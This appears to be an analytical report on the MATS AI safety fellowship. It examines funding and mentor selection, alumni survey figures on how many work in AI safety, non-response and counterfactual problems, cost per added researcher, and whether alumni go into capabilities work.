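In its report on Winter 2023-24, MATS wrote that its funding for a cohort is "somewhat determined by funders' enthusiasm for the mentors in that program". Funding limits the number of scholars. MATS doesn't describe funders as choosing or vetoing mentors. Its stated criteria for selecting mentors include how much their research might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts think of it and how much experience they have.

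A program that wants more places has a reason to pick mentors its funders like, and when one funder supplies nearly all the money, that funder's preferences matter most. MATS has argued that funding from varied sources allows larger cohorts and more varied research. For Winter 2024-25, it brought in expert advisors to help select mentors. This may weaken the funders' influence on which mentors are chosen, but not on how many scholars those mentors can take.

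## How many alumni work in AI safety, and where

In September 2026 MATS reported that 75% of its alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Earlier counts ranged from 61% to about 80%, but the groups counted and the definitions of AI safety work differed. It is much less certain how many of these alumni would have entered the field without MATS, because nobody has published a comparison with similar people who didn't attend.

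### The published counts

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, from the trial to Summer 2023, and 72 (46%) responded. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (control means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if its goals are bad). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS adds the two groups to get 78%.

One person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. MATS first reported 7% (5 of 72) but later excluded four of the five. Two had finished the program too late to belong in the survey, and two had answered in September 2024, after MATS closed the data for its statistics. Counting the two late responses would give 4.1% (3 of 74), but MATS rejects that figure because it would leave out other alumni who also answered late.

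MATS quotes the three eligible people's own descriptions of their work. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model and counts as capabilities work. Another did both alignment and pretraining at Anthropic, and the third worked on startups meant to improve AI safety.

*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* gives a lower figure for the 36 scholars in the extension cohort, 61% of whom worked full-time on AI safety in December 2024, within five months of leaving. Another 22% did some safety-related work, and 17% had not found a job.

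MATS knew that its survey was incomplete and said it was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, which is usually public. Christopher Clay, working outside MATS, did similar research for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS, and estimated that about 80% of the fellows were working in AI safety. Clay mentions that MATS's own analysis found a very similar share. The 80% figure is an average for all nine fellowships, and it is rough because Clay relied partly on AI tools and had no formal definition of AI safety work.

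MATS doesn't explain how it calculated the 75% figure on its homepage or say how many alumni it counted. If the figure covers all 631 participants, about 473 of them work in AI safety.

| Date | People counted | Share in AI safety | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid 2024 | 72 alumni of the first four cohorts | 78% | MATS survey |
| December 2024 | extension cohort of 36 | 61% full-time | MATS follow-up |
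| Not given | 647 fellows of nine programs | about 80% | Clay, from LinkedIn |
| September 2026 | MATS alumni, number not given | 75% | not given |

### What the missing answers could change

The 2024 survey received 72 answers, a 46% response rate, so it must have gone to about 157 alumni (72/0.46). Of those who answered, 56 were doing alignment or control work, including the independent researchers. The true share of alumni working in AI safety was therefore between 36% (56/157), if none of the 85 who did not answer worked in the field, and 90% (141/157), if all of them did.

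Neither extreme is likely. If half of the alumni who didn't respond worked in AI safety, the overall share would be 63%. Alumni who have left the field have less reason to answer a MATS survey, so the true figure was probably below 78%, but we can't tell from the survey how far below.

LinkedIn profiles avoid this problem because nobody has to answer anything, but they have a similar one. Clay could only find people who list their fellowship, and someone who has moved into finance or teaching has less reason to list it than someone applying to safety organizations.

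### Which work counts

The share of alumni working in AI safety depends most on whether independent research counts. Excluding it lowers the share in the 2024 survey from 78% to 49%. In the extension cohort, 61% were working full-time on safety and 33% were doing independent research. If all the independent researchers were among that 61%, only 28% of the cohort had other full-time safety positions.

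It is reasonable to count independent researchers as working in AI safety, since they do the work and some have grants to pay for it. But people can also do independent research while they look for a job. In the 2024 survey, 39% of alumni said that job recommendations would help them. One alum had been applying for safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

The 75% may also include fellows in the extension, whom MATS itself funds. If 80% of the roughly 120 Summer 2026 fellows went on to the extension, about 96 could have been on MATS funding in September. If the 75% includes them and covers all 631 participants, the share among everyone else is 70% (377 of 535). Some Winter 2026 fellows were probably still in their extension too, and excluding them would lower the share further.

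Recent cohorts can also lower the share, because some people need several months to find work, as the 17% without a job in December 2024 did. Older alumni have had time to find a position, but also to leave the field. MATS's total grew by 185 people during 2026, so almost 30% of the participants behind the latest figure had started within the past nine months. A better measure would be the share of each cohort still in the field after a fixed time, such as two years.

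Employees of AI companies are harder to classify. In the 2024 survey, safety staff at the large AI companies generally chose "alignment/control", and some also chose "capabilities". An employer's name is therefore not enough to tell what someone does, and counts based on LinkedIn often rely on little more than that name and a job title.

### Where they work

Most of the fellows whom Clay counted as working in AI safety were at nonprofits. MATS's homepage names employers of every kind, without saying how many alumni each has hired:

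- **Nonprofits:** Redwood Research, METR, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and the interpretability company Goodfire.
- **Universities:** research groups at Berkeley and New York University, and Mila, an institute in Montreal.
- **Government:** the UK AI Security Institute, where Joseph Bloom, a scholar in Winter 2023-24, leads the model transparency team.

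MATS's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also appears on the list as an employer.

Soon after the program, a third of the extension cohort were independent, 22% were doing a PhD, only 6% worked at technical safety organizations, and another 6% were building skills in industry outside AI safety. A count taken a few months after a cohort may therefore show far fewer people at established organizations than one taken years later.

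### What would have happened without MATS

MATS asked the Winter 2023-24 scholars what they might have done that winter instead. The most common answer, at 24%, was independent alignment research without a mentor, while 13% said they would have done it with a mentor. 21% would have worked at a tech company outside alignment, and 13% would have taken classes. Scholars could give several answers, so these groups may overlap, and between 24% and 37% might have done alignment research anyway.

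These answers cover only one winter of a person's career. Someone who would have taken classes that winter might have joined a safety organization a year later, and someone who would have done research alone might have run out of money and given up.

In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni also said they would have come without a stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) that people this motivated would probably have found their way into alignment research anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it picks people rather than how much it helps them. Her suspicion is reasonable, but the 30% does not show how many would have managed alone, because those alumni were willing to work unpaid in a program that gave them a mentor, housing and food. Clay's data more directly suggests that some scholars were already heading into the field,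 since 33 of the 218 MATS profiles (15%) list an earlier fellowship.

In the survey, 78% also said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The share working on alignment is coincidentally also 78%. Thomas-Walters objects to combining "possibly" with "probably", and "possibly" is a weak claim. MATS sped up publication by more than six months for 10% and by one to six months for 14%.

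Kidd, who became MATS's chief executive in 2026, replied to Thomas-Walters that the program mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, not to be the only reason they get hired. Kidd also said that MATS pays modestly and has less prestige than a job at a leading safety organization, so anyone with such an offer would presumably take it. In an earlier comment, Kidd said that without MATS, junior researchers would realistically apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails.

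A count of people who entered AI safety because of MATS can miss some of what the program adds. Such a count should exclude Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, who was already doing AI safety research on a grant before attending MATS in early 2023. Yet Hobbhahn says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", which provided time to develop Apollo's agenda and find its first staff. The quotation comes from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, who picked the testimonials to illustrate the value of such programs.

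The same essay reports a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, including AI, or seemed likely to. Only six of them (2%) named SERI MATS among the four biggest influences on their careers, while 25% named university groups. This is weak evidence about MATS today because the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, when very few people had been through the program, and because Coefficient Giving found respondents partly through the organizations it funds.

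### Better ways to measure the effect

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, found that 123 of 342 alumni (about 36%) were working roughly full-time on AI safety. It then subtracted the 18 who had been doing so before the course, which left 105 (31%). Of these, 85 had already wanted to work in the field, and 20 (6% of all alumni) had shown no interest in such a career when they applied. BlueDot believes that most of the 20 would not be in AI safety without the course. The other 85 may have benefited too, but this subtraction can't show how much.

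MATS's 78% and 75% subtract nobody. Asking scholars on arrival whether they already work in AI safety would allow at least BlueDot's first correction.

Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety training programs, including MATS, and found that none had published a comparison with people who did not take part. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above and just below the admission threshold, who should be about equally able, by checking how many in each group were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. A clear gap would be good evidence of the program's effect. Most of the data already exists, because programs keep application scores, and applicants' careers are largely public.

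The comparison would be harder at MATS because mentors make the final choice and no single score decides admission. It would also apply only to borderline applicants, while MATS expects most of its impact to come from a few exceptional people. Thomas-Walters replies that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship.

One commenter suggested a stricter test: having MATS choose at random among its best applicants. Kidd objected that weaker fellows would waste volunteer mentors' time and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Comparing past applicants would avoid the first problem, and much of the second because the early cohorts left years ago.

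Even a perfect comparison of applicants would not show whether employers would otherwise have hired someone equally good. If they would have, hiring a MATS alumnus adds nobody to the field. Finding out would require asking employers about the other candidates. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact, but it has not published them. MATS was working on a new impact analysis of its own in 2026.

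### The cost of one more person in the field

MATS forecast that an extra scholar would cost $35,000. With 75% of alumni working in AI safety, that is about $47,000 for each alumnus in the field ($35,000/0.75). This figure assumes that none of them would be there without MATS. The Winter 2023-24 answers suggest that 24% to 37% of scholars would have been in the field anyway. At 37%, only 38 in every 100 scholars would be there because of MATS (75 − 37), at a cost of about $92,000 each ($35,000/0.38). At 24%, the cost would be about $69,000 each.

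These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because they assume that everyone who would have done alignment research that winter would still be doing it years later. They also apply averages for all scholars to one extra scholar, who may be less likely than the average scholar to stay in the field. The $35,000 excludes the cost of staff, the mentor's time and probably any extension. At the upper estimate of $61,000 for an extra place in Summer 2026, the same two calculations give about $81,000 and $161,000.

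The calculation also leaves out the value of getting people into the field sooner, which Kidd calls MATS's main purpose. If MATS only brought each of these alumni into the field a year early, $47,000 would buy one extra year of a researcher's work. If it brought them in six months early, a year of work would cost twice as much. Either could be good value, but the money would be buying at most a year of each person's work rather than a whole career.

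### Does MATS feed capabilities work?

Some critics worry that programs like MATS also train people who go on to make AI more powerful, which would leave less time to make it safe. The 2024 survey suggests that this is rare, since it found 56 people working in alignment and one in capabilities. In MATS's later career data, the ratio is much lower, at eight to one. Clay says MATS found that about 80% of alumni work in safety, which would mean that about 10% work on capabilities. The ratios may differ because some alumni changed jobs after 2024, but alumni in capabilities may also have been less willing to answer the survey.

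Clay estimated that 4.5% of fellows from the nine programs, around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. This isn't directly comparable with the 10%, because some of those jobs may have nothing to do with capabilities, and people can do capabilities work at other companies.

One defense of MATS is that safety researchers are so few that the program could raise their share of the field even if half its alumni worked on capabilities. Suppose the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of ten to one. If MATS added 500 people to each group, the ratio would fall to seven to one (10,500 to 1,500). These numbers are invented, and every count of MATS alumni shows far fewer than half working on capabilities. In this example, the ratio falls as long as more than one in eleven of the people MATS adds go into safety.

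But a better ratio doesn't necessarily mean less danger. In the example, the number of people making AI more powerful also grows by 5%, and whether 500 more safety researchers make up for that depends on how much effect each kind of researcher has. Someone on MATS's side suggested in a reply that one new safety researcher could offset about 100 new capabilities researchers, or perhaps 10. By either estimate, a ratio of eight to one in favor of safety is overwhelmingly good. But if one capabilities researcher does as much harm as ten safety researchers do good, the same ratio would mean that MATS makes things worse.

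Judging MATS's effect on the number of alumni in capabilities work also requires estimating how many would have done that work without the program. A fifth of the Winter 2023-24 scholars said they might otherwise have worked at a tech company outside alignment, so some alumni now in capabilities might have gone into it anyway. Others might never have been hired by a leading AI company without the skills and contacts they gained in the program.
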